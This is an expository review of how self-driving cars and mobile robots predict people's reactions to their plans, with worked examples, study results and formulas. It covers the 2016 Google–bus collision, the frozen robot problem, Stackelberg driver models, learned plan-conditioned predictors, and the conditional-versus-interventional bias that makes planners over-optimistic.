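# Optimism in robot planning that relies on predictions of how people will react to the plan

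## How robots predict people and plan around them

Self-driving cars and other mobile robots plan their movements partly by predicting what the people around them will do, and some of their failures come from predictions that were too favorable to the plan. In an early public example, a Google self-driving car struck a city bus in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. The car had pulled to the right-hand edge of a wide lane to prepare for a turn, but sandbags near a storm drain blocked its path. It stopped, waited for some other vehicles to pass, then angled back toward the middle of the lane at about 2 miles per hour and hit the side of a bus traveling at 15. The project, which later became Waymo, wrote in its monthly report *Scenes from the streets* (2016) that the car had detected the bus "but predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it".

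Google's filing with the California regulators gives much the same account. METRO Magazine's *Google autonomous car strikes Calif. city bus* (2016) dates the filing to 23 February and quotes Google as saying that the vehicle and its test driver "believed the bus would slow or allow the Google (autonomous vehicle) to continue". A summary of the filing by the German broadcaster DW attributes that belief to the test driver alone. Google accepted some responsibility, saying there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. It also changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

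The company did not disclose in any of these accounts what kind of predictor the car used. Its explanation, that the car was ahead of the bus, is consistent with either a hand-written rule or a learned model, and doesn't suggest that the software made a separate forecast of the bus for each movement the car might make. The collision is therefore an example of a plan that needed someone to give way, but it isn't evidence about the learned, plan-dependent predictors that researchers have worried about since. The test driver, watching the bus in the mirror, made the same forecast as the car, and that forecast may have been reasonable even though it was wrong in this case.

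### The planning loop

Most planners that rely on predictions of people repeat a short loop many times during a drive. The software generates a set of candidate plans, each a trajectory that the robot (in driving papers, the "ego vehicle") could follow over the next several seconds. It forecasts how nearby people will move, then scores each candidate against that forecast, typically for progress, comfort and closeness to others. The robot carries out only the first step of the best-scoring plan before it observes the scene again and repeats the process. Replanning limits the damage from a bad forecast, but a car that has already started to enter a lane has fewer ways to undo the move.

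The loop can be very simple. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner called PDM-Closed that considers 15 candidate plans along the center of its lane, with different target speeds and sideways offsets. It assumes every other vehicle will keep its current velocity and picks the highest-scoring candidate.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version. Its planner generates many candidate plans by adding random disturbances to its current sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and a learned model generates several possible reactions of the surrounding traffic to each. Each candidate i has a cost Sᵢ, averaged over those reactions. The planner blends the candidates into one command sequence,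 weighting each in proportion to exp(−(Sᵢ − S_min)/β), where S_min is the lowest cost and β controls how strongly the lowest-cost candidates dominate. It applies the first command, shifts the rest forward by one step, and repeats. Because forecasting reactions to every candidate would take too long, Mustafa and colleagues cluster similar candidates and forecast once per cluster, assuming that people react in much the same way to similar plans.

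### What a predictor takes in and puts out

A learned trajectory predictor is a neural network trained on recordings of traffic. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) describes one with fairly typical inputs, built at Waymo and the University of Pennsylvania. It receives the position, velocity, acceleration, heading and rate of turn of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the scene, sampled five times a second for up to two seconds of history. It also receives the lane markings and whether each vehicle's turn signal is on. It then forecasts the next 15 seconds of movement for up to 20 of the closest vehicles.

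The output for each vehicle is a distribution over several futures, because the recordings show what drivers did but never what they intended. Take a driver approaching a point where another car wants to merge. The driver may brake and let the car in, or may hold speed and pass. A predictor that had to name one path would do best, on average error, by naming something in between, which is a path that almost no driver takes. Tolstaya and colleagues instead have the network put out K possible trajectories, each with a probability πₖ and, at each time step t, a bell-shaped spread around an expected position. If H is the human's future path, with position hₜ at time t, the forecast is

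p(H | past, R) = Σₖ πₖ · ∏ₜ N(hₜ ; μₖₜ, Cₖₜ)

where N is the normal distribution, μₖₜ the expected position, Cₖₜ the spread, and R the robot's plan. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the paths that people in the recordings took. Other predictors reach the same end by a different route. The model in the planner of Mustafa and colleagues is autoregressive, meaning that it generates the future one time step at a time, each step depending only on earlier ones, and running it repeatedly from the same starting point yields a spread of futures.

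Most of the later argument depends on whether a predictor takes R, the robot's candidate plan, into account. An unconditioned predictor estimates p(H | past), what people will do given only what has happened so far. The planner computes this forecast once and evaluates every candidate plan against it. A plan-conditioned predictor estimates p(H | past, R), what people will do given the past and one candidate plan, so the planner needs a new forecast for each candidate or cluster of candidates. This is also called conditional behavior prediction or ego-conditioned prediction. Tolstaya and colleagues trained a single network to do both by supplying the recorded future of one vehicle in 95 percent of the training samples and withholding it in the rest.

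The two forecasts are related by simple averaging:

p(H | past) = Σ_R p(R | past) · p(H | past, R)

Suppose that in recordings of a certain kind of merge, the merging driver pushes in 20 percent of the time. The other driver yields in 90 percent of those cases, but in only 10 percent of the cases where the merging driver hangs back. The unconditioned forecast of yielding is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 percent, whatever plan the robot is considering. A planner that uses this forecast will mostly wait, and in dense traffic it may wait indefinitely, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. A planner that uses the 90 percent forecast, which is conditioned on pushing in, will push in. That may be a mistake, because the 90 percent comes from cases where a human driver chose to push in. An interventional prediction (a forecast of what people would do if the robot were made to follow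 the plan) might give a different number.

### Optimism and accepted risk

Let u(R, H) be the value of the outcome when the robot follows plan R and people do H. For each candidate plan, the planner averages u(R, H) over its forecast of H, and it picks the plan R* with the highest average. Optimism, as distinct from boldness, is the planner's average for R* minus the average value the robot would actually get by carrying out R* in many situations of the same kind.

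Suppose a self-driving car can either push into a lane or wait. Pushing in is worth 1 if the other driver gives way and −20 if not, and waiting is worth 0. The predictor puts the chance of giving way at 99 percent, so the planner values pushing in at 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 and goes. If drivers give way only 90 percent of the time, the true average value is 0.90 − 2.00 = −1.10. The planner's estimate is therefore too optimistic by 1.89, and with the correct forecast the planner would have waited.

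Suppose a second planner faces the same merge, but its designers valued getting in at 5 rather than 1, and it correctly predicts a 90 percent chance that the other driver will yield. It computes an expected value of 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5 and pushes in. One time in ten, the other driver does not yield. Other road users would probably object to those values, but this planner's optimism is zero because its average result matches what it computed. A better forecast would fix the first planner, but this one needs different values or a rule.

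Mustafa and colleagues came close to separating the two in an experiment. All their planners explicitly penalize risk in the same way, with a penalty proportional to the estimated probability of collision and a further large penalty once that probability passes a threshold. They simulated an on-ramp merge 20 times per planner, with drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. Three simpler plan-conditioned planners collided in 15, 20 and 25 percent of runs, and the full method in none. A planner with unconditioned forecasts collided in 10 percent and took the longest to merge. Since the penalty for risk was the same throughout, Mustafa and colleagues attribute the collisions of the plan-conditioned versions to overly optimistic predictions. That is plausible, but 15 percent of 20 runs is only three collisions, and their tables omit the collision probabilities that the planners computed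 beforehand, which would have to be compared with the collision rates to measure optimism as defined above.

The definition concerns an average, so a single collision, like the one in Mountain View, cannot establish optimism, nor can a smooth drive rule it out. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) labels one planner "overconfident". That planner reached its goal every time but had a near-collision whenever the other car did not yield. The definition also concerns the chosen plan, which the planner chose because its score was high. If prediction errors make some plans in a large set of candidates look better than they are and others look worse, the plan with the top score will tend to be one that looks better than it is. Optimism can therefore arise even when the predictor's errors average out to zero.

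### Recordings, open-loop tests and closed-loop tests

Predictors learn from large amounts of recorded driving. The training set of Tolstaya and colleagues covers 19 million scenes, or 18 years of continuous driving. The easiest way to evaluate a predictor is to hold back some of the recordings, give the network the first seconds of each, and measure how far its forecast is from what people did next. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the recording is fixed and the people in it cannot react. On this kind of test, Tolstaya and colleagues found that giving the network the other vehicle's future path lowered the average error by about 10 percent, with each forecast weighted by its probability.

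Each recording, however, contains only the plan that the driver followed and one response to it. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) point out in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that a static dataset therefore cannot measure a predictor's accuracy on an arbitrary plan, and a planner queries the predictor with arbitrary plans all the time. The 10 percent gain holds for plans that human drivers chose, in the circumstances where they chose them.

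Open-loop tests of whole planners have a related weakness. They compare the planned path with the path the recorded driver took, so the robot never has to replan from a position that its own earlier mistakes led to. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) makes this point about errors that compound as the robot keeps replanning from such positions. In the highway work zones of *WorkIng* (2026), open-loop replay could not show how a planner trades progress against safety, because the recording had already fixed how far the car would get.

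In a closed-loop test, the robot acts in simulation or on the road, and the researcher scores what happens. Distelzweig and colleagues tested several planners both ways in nuPlan, a simulator built on real driving logs. The planners included PDM-Closed; GameFormer, a network that forecasts the robot and the surrounding vehicles together; and DTPP, which builds a tree of candidate plans and uses a plan-conditioned predictor on its branches. The scores below are out of 100, on a standard set of 1,118 scenarios.

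| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others replay the recording | Closed-loop, other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 42.52 | 92.84 | 92.28 |
| DTPP | 67.05 | 64.54 | 68.23 |
| GameFormer | 76.33 | 34.99 | 34.98 |

The ranking in the first column reverses in the other two. How closely a planner resembles a human driver is evidently a poor guide to how well it drives, at least on these scenarios, most of which involve little interaction. PDM-Closed's score dropped to 41.88 on 80 harder scenarios, with jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic.

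Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation when the question is whether people give way. In some tests, the other vehicles replay a recording, so they cannot yield to the robot even if a real driver would have. In reactive tests, the vehicles follow a formula. nuPlan uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but its pedestrians still replay their recorded paths. The simulator's designers therefore partly determine how often simulated drivers make room. A low score also does not necessarily mean that the forecasts were bad. When Distelzweig and colleagues replaced DTPP's forecasts with the true reactions of the other vehicles, its score in the reactive test fell from 68.23 to 64.04. Tests on real roads would avoid the simulated drivers, but Tang and colleagues consider it expensive and dangerous to study people's responses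 to aggressive plans there.

### Four diagnoses

Researchers have offered four explanations of why planners count on people giving way, each with its own correction. Tang and colleagues argue that a plan-conditioned predictor treats the robot's plan as an observation that helps reveal what the people in the recordings were about to do, when it should treat the plan as an action to which people have yet to respond. Others blame the search. A planner that optimizes over everyone's moves at once, like the one in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), selects the human response that scores best even though it controls only one of the cars. A third group blames the training data, in which dangerous events are rare, as Ma, Huang and colleagues stress in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), and few drivers tried the unusual plans that a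 planner may consider. The fourth explanation concerns what a robot may rely on. On this view, even an accurate forecast that people will probably give way does not justify a plan that is safe only if they do.

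## The case for predicting how people react to the robot's plan

Researchers who favor plan-conditioned prediction point out that people in crowds and traffic make room for each other. A robot that plans as if no one will make room for it will often find no way through. These researchers argue that a forecast made without the robot's plan leaves out the one influence on other people that the robot controls. The argument began with robots moving among pedestrians, some years before researchers trained large networks to make plan-conditioned forecasts for cars.

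### The frozen robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, a planner that forecasts people's movements and then looks for a path around them rates every path as unsafe. The robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. People walk through the same crowds without much trouble, so a usable path evidently exists.

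One explanation is that the forecasts are too vague. A simple tracker projects each person forward at their current velocity and adds some uncertainty at each step. A few seconds into the forecast, the areas that people might occupy cover the floor. If this were the whole problem, better forecasts would solve it, and several groups did model individual walkers in more detail or cap the uncertainty. In his Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that these changes would help only in fairly sparse crowds.

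His argument runs as follows. The planner gives each candidate plan R a cost J(R). To compute it, the planner takes the length of the path plus penalties for collisions, written c(R, H₁, …, Hₙ), and averages this over its forecast for the n people nearby. Now suppose that the forecast is perfect, so that the planner knows the exact path hᵢ of every person. The average reduces to a single value:

J(R) = c(R, h₁, …, hₙ)

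The paths hᵢ stay the same whichever plan the planner tries. The floor has a fixed area and each additional person takes up some of it, so the lowest cost available to the robot tends to rise as the crowd grows. Uncertainty tends to raise it further because it spreads each person's predicted position over more of the floor. Even with no uncertainty, the robot would still be searching for a gap that nobody has opened yet.

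Suppose four people walk side by side toward a robot in a corridor 3 meters wide. Each person is half a meter wide, which leaves five gaps of 20 centimeters. A robot half a meter wide can't fit through any of them, even if it knows exactly where the four will walk. If the two people in the middle each move outward by 20 centimeters, and the outer two by 10, the middle gap grows to 60 centimeters and the robot fits. Trautman reports a real case in a dining hall, where a robot that expected no cooperation detoured so widely around the diners that it hit a wall. In the recorded tracks, the diners pass between one another.

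The same reasoning applies to the merge discussed earlier. More training data would refine the unconditioned forecast of 26 percent, but the forecast would still average over pushing in and hanging back, the two plans the robot is choosing between.

Trautman's own remedy, however, is not plan-conditioned prediction. He considers the conditional forecast p(H | past, R) and rejects it, on the grounds that it encodes the idea that everyone will give way to the robot. He expects this to produce an "obnoxious" robot and possibly a dangerous one. He treats the robot as one more member of the crowd instead, and models everyone's paths together:

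p(R, H₁, …, Hₙ | past) ∝ ψ · p(R | past) · ∏ᵢ p(Hᵢ | past)

The factor ψ links the paths. For every pair of movers and every time step, it includes a term 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets the distance at which they begin to affect each other, and α sets how strongly. The term is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls toward 1 − α as they meet, so combinations of paths that contain near-collisions become improbable. The planner looks for the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own path in it. Trautman argues that this is safer than assuming the robot controls the crowd, because as the robot gets closer to someone who isn't making room, the observations outweigh its initial expectation of cooperation and it goes around them.

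He tested the method in the dining hall at peak hours, as part of a study with 488 runs. According to the counts reproduced in Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, a planner that predicted people's movements independently of the robot was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs, and the cooperative planner was unsafe in 21 of 108. A larger share of the cooperative planner's runs took place in sparse crowds, which favors it in the overall comparison, but it also did better at most comparable densities. In one middle density band, it was unsafe in 2 of 13 runs, against 12 of 16 for the other planner. In the two densest bands, it was unsafe in all five of its runs. The thesis calls the cooperative planner's performance comparable to that of people steering the robot by remote control, but in the reproduced results the human operators did better at every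 density.

This is good evidence that a robot in a crowd needs to expect some cooperation, but weaker evidence for conditioning its predictions on its plan, because the study did not test that. Trautman later noted in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) that planners which treat people as independent of the robot can move too cautiously when they underestimate cooperation and too aggressively when they overestimate it, so leaving the robot out of the forecast does not guarantee caution.

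### Modeling the other driver's response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applies a version of the argument to driving. It argues that cars which predict other drivers and then stay out of their way become defensive and opaque, meaning that people can't easily tell what the car is about to do. A longer version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), grants that the usual approach is physically safe but objects that it wastes opportunities to coordinate. It argues that since a car's movements affect other drivers whether or not its software takes this into account, the software may as well plan with the effect in mind.

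Their car contains an explicit model of the other driver, who is assumed to plan as well as possible for their own goals. If r_H is the value that the human places on an outcome and r_R the value that the robot's designers place on it, the planner solves two problems, one inside the other:

H*(R) = the path H that maximizes r_H(R, H)

R* = the plan R that maximizes r_R(R, H*(R))

For each candidate plan, the software works out the human's best response, then picks the plan whose response suits the robot best. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of the research, describes this method as what game theorists call a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The software models the human's values as a weighted sum of features of the driving situation. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights from examples of human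 driving, looking for values that would make that driving a sensible choice.

Some of the plans this optimization produces look like communication, though nobody programmed them as signals. The car blocks two lanes so that a driver behind moves to a third, or backs up slightly at an intersection so that another driver goes first. In another scenario, which Sadigh and colleagues showed on a poster, the car merges ahead of a human driver, predicting that the driver will brake. The team also ran a user study in which people drove the other car, and concluded that the robot could change people's driving in the ways it had planned.

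That result supports the basic premise, because a planner whose forecasts don't depend on its own plan cannot plan for such effects. But the result concerns only whether the car could influence people, and a planner also needs an estimate of how often that influence fails. The model cannot provide this estimate because H*(R) is a single best response. If the human's best response to a merge is to brake, the planner treats braking as certain.

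The model also assumes that the human knows the robot's plan over the whole planning horizon, because H*(R) is the best response to all of R. A real driver sees only what the car has done so far. Suppose the plan is to hold position for one second and then cut in, and the other driver responds by braking at 2 meters per second squared. The modeled driver can begin braking at once. If a real driver brakes only when the car starts to cut in, then three seconds into the plan they will be 5 meters further forward than the planner expected. The software can detect the discrepancy when it replans, but by then the robot may be partly in the lane.

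### Learning responses from recordings

Learned predictors use recordings to estimate a distribution over people's responses, rather than a single best response. This is probably the best available answer to Trautman's objection, because a conditional forecast can include people who don't give way. If one driver in ten holds their speed when another car pushes in, a well-trained predictor should put the chance of that at about 10 percent, and the planner can weigh it against the benefit of merging.

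Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* that such models let robots anticipate how people may react to their actions, which makes the models instrumental to safe and proactive planning. Their tutorial covers the conditional variational autoencoder, a type of network that turns random draws into different possible futures, such as a driver yielding in one and passing in another. Trajectron++, an influential predictor from the same line of research, can take the robot's planned motion as an additional input. It processes the whole plan at once, so the robot's later planned actions can affect the forecast of people's earlier actions (a future leak).

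A planner needs to know, in the words of Tolstaya and colleagues, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Models that generate everyone's movements step by step could already answer this, because the planner can fix the robot's movements to plan X and let the model generate everyone else's. Tolstaya and colleagues considered such models risky to use on the road because errors compound from step to step and modeling all the vehicles jointly is often too slow. Predictors that produce a complete trajectory in one pass were the popular choice for self-driving cars, but they ignored the robot's plan, so their predictions had to cover every plan it might follow. Tolstaya and colleagues built a network that also predicts in one pass but takes the robot's plan as an input.

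During training, one vehicle in each scene is chosen at random as the query vehicle, and the network receives that vehicle's recorded future. At planning time, a candidate plan replaces the recorded future. Because the query vehicle can be any car in the scene, the network learns from interactions between human drivers as well as those involving the recording car. The training set contains 1.9 billion examples of vehicles to forecast.

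Average error fell by about 10 percent when the network received the plan at its first stage, where it interprets the scene. When Tolstaya and colleagues supplied the plan only at the last stage, the error fell by just half a percent. The 10 percent figure weights the errors of six forecast paths by their probabilities. On a measure that counts only the closest of the six, the error fell by 3 percent, and by only about 1 percent on Argoverse, a public dataset. Knowing the plan therefore seems to help mainly in judging which of several responses is likely, and less in working out what the responses could be. That is useful for planning, which depends more on how likely others are to yield than on the exact path they will take.

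An average over all traffic may understate the benefit, because most vehicles in a recording have little effect on each other. To find the ones that do, Tolstaya and colleagues define an interactivity score for two vehicles A and B:

I(A, B) = Σ_A p(A | past) · D( p(B | past, A) ‖ p(B | past) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution differs from another and is zero if they are the same. The score is the average shift in the forecast for B when the predictor is given A's path. In practice the software uses A's six most likely paths. In the merge example, specifying that the car will push in raises the forecast of yielding from 26 to 90 percent, a divergence of 0.92. Specifying that it will hang back lowers the forecast from 26 to 10 percent, a divergence of 0.08. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the interactivity score is about 0.25.

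Across almost 9 million pairs of vehicles, knowing the other vehicle's path generally improved accuracy more when the score was high. The average gain fell at the very highest scores because many of those pairs were close together but nearly stationary, which left little distance error to reduce. The score can also help a car choose which vehicles to forecast in detail when time is limited. Tolstaya and colleagues tried to predict the self-driving car's own path from only a few surrounding vehicles. Choosing those vehicles by interactivity worked better than choosing the nearest ones when they kept up to four, but worse when they kept more.

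The score is symmetric, so I(A, B) always equals I(B, A). A high value means that the two futures are related, but we can't tell from it whether either driver was responding to the other or, if so, which one.

### Recent work

Researchers are still developing the approach. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, present a plan-conditioned predictor called CiT. One part of the network uses the recent past to estimate what each surrounding vehicle is about to do, and another part uses the robot's future path. The network then uses each estimate to revise the other. Zhao and colleagues claim that CiT needs only a rough version of the plan. They trained it with the robot's future path sampled five times a second, but tested it with one position per second.

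In tests on two highway traffic datasets, CiT's average error over five seconds was lower than the best competing method's by 4 percent on NGSIM and 7 percent on HighD. Most of the competing methods do not receive the robot's future path, so these figures reflect both the extra information and a better network. PiP, an earlier plan-conditioned predictor, does receive the path, and CiT's error was 21 percent lower than PiP's on NGSIM and 14 percent lower on HighD.

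Zhao and colleagues also report versions of CiT with parts removed, which help separate the two effects. A version given the surrounding vehicles' past but not the robot's future had an average error of 1.98 on NGSIM. Adding the robot's future, with a standard method for combining the two, reduced the error only to 1.95, while the full network reached 1.67. On HighD, the errors for the same three versions were 1.55, 1.39 and 1.06. The versions also differ in architecture, which confounds the comparison, but the results suggest that on some roads access to the plan improves predictions only slightly unless the network is good at relating the plan to what the other drivers are doing.

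Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Aware End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Ego-Centric Joint Scene Modeling*, apply a related idea to end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a trajectory for the car. They argue that most such networks predict the motion of the car and its neighbors too independently. The trajectories can each be reasonable alone but incompatible, as when the car merges into a gap that its neighbor is predicted to have already closed.

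Their system, CaAD, learns several versions of the near future, each with a path for the car and matching paths for the other vehicles. In training, it selects the version in which the car's path is closest to the recording. It then adjusts that version to fit what the other vehicles did, but only for vehicles whose forecast paths might collide with the car's route. The rest keep their separate forecasts. Moon and colleagues claim that this produces more coherent behavior in dense traffic, and show an example in which the car drives through a gap between vehicles where separate forecasts might have led to deadlock. In their simulated driving tests, adding the joint forecasts raised the success rate from 63 to 76 percent on a reduced set of routes.

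CaAD makes joint forecasts only during training, where they shape the network. It is not strictly a plan-conditioned predictor, because no planner ever gives it a candidate plan and receives a forecast of how people would respond. The result supports the broader claim that a driving system benefits from learning how its own movements and other people's relate, but it provides little evidence of how reliably a predictor can answer the question that Tolstaya and colleagues posed.

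### Accuracy on recorded plans

The accuracy gains reported by Tolstaya and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues come from open-loop tests on plans that drivers actually followed. In these tests, a plan can improve the forecast without influencing anyone. Tolstaya and colleagues show two cars in parallel lanes that slow down together because a traffic light has changed. A network given the information that one car will slow can forecast the other more accurately, and this counts as a gain even though neither driver is reacting to the other.

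Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot distinguish correlation from causation here. They propose computing how probable a plan is under the unconditioned forecast before using it as a query, to judge whether the network can predict accurately. This should screen out plans unlike anything in the recordings, but it would not exclude the slowing car, because slowing down near an intersection is ordinary.

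CaAD's training has a similar limitation. In a second stage, Moon and colleagues sample many paths for the car, including ones that the recorded driver did not take, and reward the better ones. But they compute the rewards from how the other vehicles moved in the recording, when those vehicles were responding, if at all, to the path that the driver took.

The test that thinned the robot's path to one position per second shows that CiT's network can work with a coarse description of the plan. The path still came from the recording, so the test does not show how accurate CiT's forecasts are for the other plans a planner would compare.

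## The view that conditioning mistakes a plan for an observation

Plan-conditioned predictors improve accuracy on plans that human drivers chose. A driver's choice depends on what the other drivers are doing, so a recorded plan is evidence about those drivers. A robot's candidate plan doesn't provide this evidence, because the robot's software made it up and nobody has reacted to it yet. Tang and colleagues argue that a plan-conditioned predictor treats a candidate plan like a recorded one, which makes its forecasts too favorable to aggressive plans.

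### A driver who slows first

Suppose a company has recorded many merges in which another driver approaches the gap and has a 30 percent chance of slowing. The merging driver watches, then merges in 90 percent of cases if the other driver slowed and in 10 percent if not. To keep the example simple, the other driver ignores whatever the merging driver does.

In 100 such merges, the other driver slows in 30, and the merging driver goes in 27 of those. In the remaining 70, the merging driver goes 7 times. That makes 34 merges in which the merging driver goes, so

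p(slowed | go) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.79

A predictor trained on enough of these recordings will put the chance that the other driver slows at 79 percent when given the plan to go. That figure correctly describes the recordings. But if a self-driving car commits to going before the other driver has done anything, this doesn't make that driver more likely to slow, and they will still do so only 30 percent of the time.

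Let going be worth 10 if the other driver yields and −20 if not, and let waiting be worth 0. The value of going is then

(27/34) × 10 − (7/34) × 20 = 3.8 with the predictor's figure

0.30 × 10 − 0.70 × 20 = −11 with the true one

The planner goes, expects 3.8, and gets −11 on average. Its optimism, as defined earlier, is 14.8.

The forecast for waiting is wrong in the opposite direction. The merging driver waits in 66 of the 100 merges, and the other driver has slowed in only 3 of them, so

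p(slowed | wait) = 0.03 / 0.66 = 0.045

With the values above, this error does no harm, because waiting is worth 0 whatever the other driver does. But robots usually wait in order to go later. Suppose a robot that waits can still merge, for the same value of 10, whenever the other driver slows. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, but the planner computes 0.45. The planner overvalues going and undervalues waiting, and both errors make it more likely to go.

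Replanning provides some protection, because a robot that checks again before it enters the lane can detect that the other driver has not slowed. The error is most dangerous when the plan commits the robot early, for instance by having it accelerate until it can no longer stop before the gap.

### Conditioning and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized a notation for this difference. In this notation, p(H | past, R) is the forecast of people's movements given that we observe a driver in the robot's place following R. The forecast becomes p(H | past, do(R)) when something outside the recorded situation makes the robot follow R, whatever the other drivers are doing. A planner needs this second forecast, the interventional prediction.

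In the example, the probability of each combination in the recordings is a product of two factors:

p(slowed, go) = p(slowed) · p(go | slowed)

Conditioning on "go" keeps both factors and rescales their product so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factor p(go | slowed) is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for a driver who didn't slow, so a decision to go counts as strong evidence of slowing. Intervening deletes this factor, because the robot's software has replaced the process the factor describes. This leaves p(slowed | do(go)) = p(slowed) = 0.3.

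Here the interventional forecast equals the unconditioned one, but only because the other driver ignores the merging car. Suppose instead that half of the drivers who haven't slowed will brake if a car pushes in. Then the chance that the other driver yields, by slowing first or by braking afterwards, has three different values:

| Forecast of yielding | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | 0.3 + 0.07 × 0.5 | 0.34 |
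| Interventional, do(go) | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Conditional on go | (0.27 + 0.07 × 0.5) / 0.34 | 0.90 |

The unconditioned forecast leaves out most of the robot's influence, and the conditional forecast overstates it. A correct interventional forecast would therefore account for that influence, as supporters of plan-conditioned prediction want, without treating the plan as a clue. With these numbers, going is worth −0.5, so the robot should still wait, but the decision is close.

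### Two cars approaching a crossing

Tang and colleagues demonstrate the error in a simulation of two cars driving toward a point where their paths cross. Both cars follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which also controls the reactive vehicles in nuPlan. Every 0.2 seconds, the car that would reach the crossing sooner at its current speed gets the right of way and drives on, while the other aims to stop at the crossing. Random disturbances to the acceleration make each run different.

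Both cars start 15 meters from the crossing. The human's car is traveling at 8 meters per second and the robot's at 5, so the human is 1.9 seconds away, the robot is 3, and the human has the right of way. The robot plans to accelerate at 5 meters per second squared until it reaches 10 meters per second. If the human held a constant speed, the two cars would reach the crossing about an eighth of a second apart. But the robot would not gain the right of way, and the simulated human would have no reason to yield, until 0.75 seconds into the plan, when the human would be 9 meters from the crossing.

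Tang and colleagues compute the conditional forecast with a method called likelihood weighting. In each simulated run, the robot follows its plan and the human's car responds at each step. They weight the run by the probability that a driver obeying the model would have made the robot's moves in those circumstances. A run in which the human's car happens to slow early gets a large weight, because that is when a driver in the robot's place would accelerate, while a run in which the human's car keeps coming gets very little. For the interventional forecast, they run the plan many times and count every run equally.

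In the histograms, drawn from 10,000 trials, the human always yields under the conditional forecast and the cars never collide. When the robot carries out the plan, the human sometimes doesn't yield, and a human who does yield starts to slow much later than forecast. The random disturbances in this simulation are large, with a standard deviation of 4 meters per second squared, compared with the model's ordinary acceleration of 1, so the size of the gap may differ for steadier drivers.

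Tang and colleagues explain the result with two causal graphs. Each has one node per car per time step. In the graph for the recordings, arrows run from both cars' states at one step to both cars' states at the next, because each driver reacts to the other. If we observe that the robot's car accelerated at the third step, we can reason backward along the arrow from the human's car at the second step and conclude that the human had probably slowed. The graph for the intervention has no arrows into the robot's later states, because the robot follows its plan whatever the human does. The arrows from the robot to the human remain, so the human can still react to what the robot has done, but we can't infer anything about the human's earlier moves from the robot's later ones.

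They also describe the conditional forecast as what the human would do if they knew the robot's plan in advance. This picture is useful but can mislead, because in the merge example the other driver slows without knowing anything about the merging driver's intentions. The forecast is wrong because it comes from an unrepresentative sample of merges, those in which a human driver thought it was safe to go.

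### A test for the future leak

A learned predictor has no explicit causal graph to inspect, so Tang and colleagues look for a symptom in its forecasts called the future leak. The leak occurs when the robot's movements four seconds from now help the predictor forecast what people do in the next two seconds. People can't react to movements that haven't happened, so the predictor must be using the plan as a clue to what they will do.

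They measure it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They split the robot's recorded path over six seconds into three segments of two seconds each. Let ν(S) be the network's accuracy over the first two seconds when it receives only the segments in the set S. The contribution of segment i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)] / (n · C(n−1, |S|))

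where S ranges over all sets of the other segments, n is the number of segments (here three), and C(n−1, |S|) counts the sets of the same size as S. In other words, φᵢ is the average improvement from adding segment i to whatever the network already has. The network can't accept a path with holes in it, so Tang and colleagues fill the missing segments with samples from another predictor that forecasts the robot's own movement. For a predictor without a leak, the later two segments should contribute almost nothing.

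Tang and colleagues applied the test to the forecasting network Trajectron++ on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The robot's plan enters the network through three channels. The first feeds the plan one step at a time into the part that generates the forecast, and causes no leak. The second is active only during training. The third compresses the whole plan into a summary, which helps set a hidden variable that selects among broad kinds of future, such as yielding or passing. That variable affects the forecast from the first step on, so the end of the plan can influence the beginning of the forecast. They also tested a version with the third channel masked.

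In the original network, the three segments reduced the average error over the first two seconds by 0.0148, 0.0049 and 0.0044 meters. With the channel masked, the reductions were 0.0053, 0.0000 and 0.0000. These figures are Shapley values, which add up to the whole improvement, so about two fifths of the original network's benefit from the plan came from movements that the robot had not yet made. The shares are similar for the other two accuracy measures. The reductions in distance error average only a few centimeters but vary greatly between scenes. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to show only in the small proportion of scenes where people interact closely.

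The table compares both versions with a network that doesn't receive the plan. The distances are for the closest of six forecast paths, and lower is better in every column.

| Trajectron++ version | Average distance error | Final distance error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the robot's plan | 1.73 | 4.02 | 1.86 |
| With the plan, all channels | 1.61 | 3.76 | 1.61 |
| With the plan, leaking channel masked | 1.61 | 3.72 | 1.77 |

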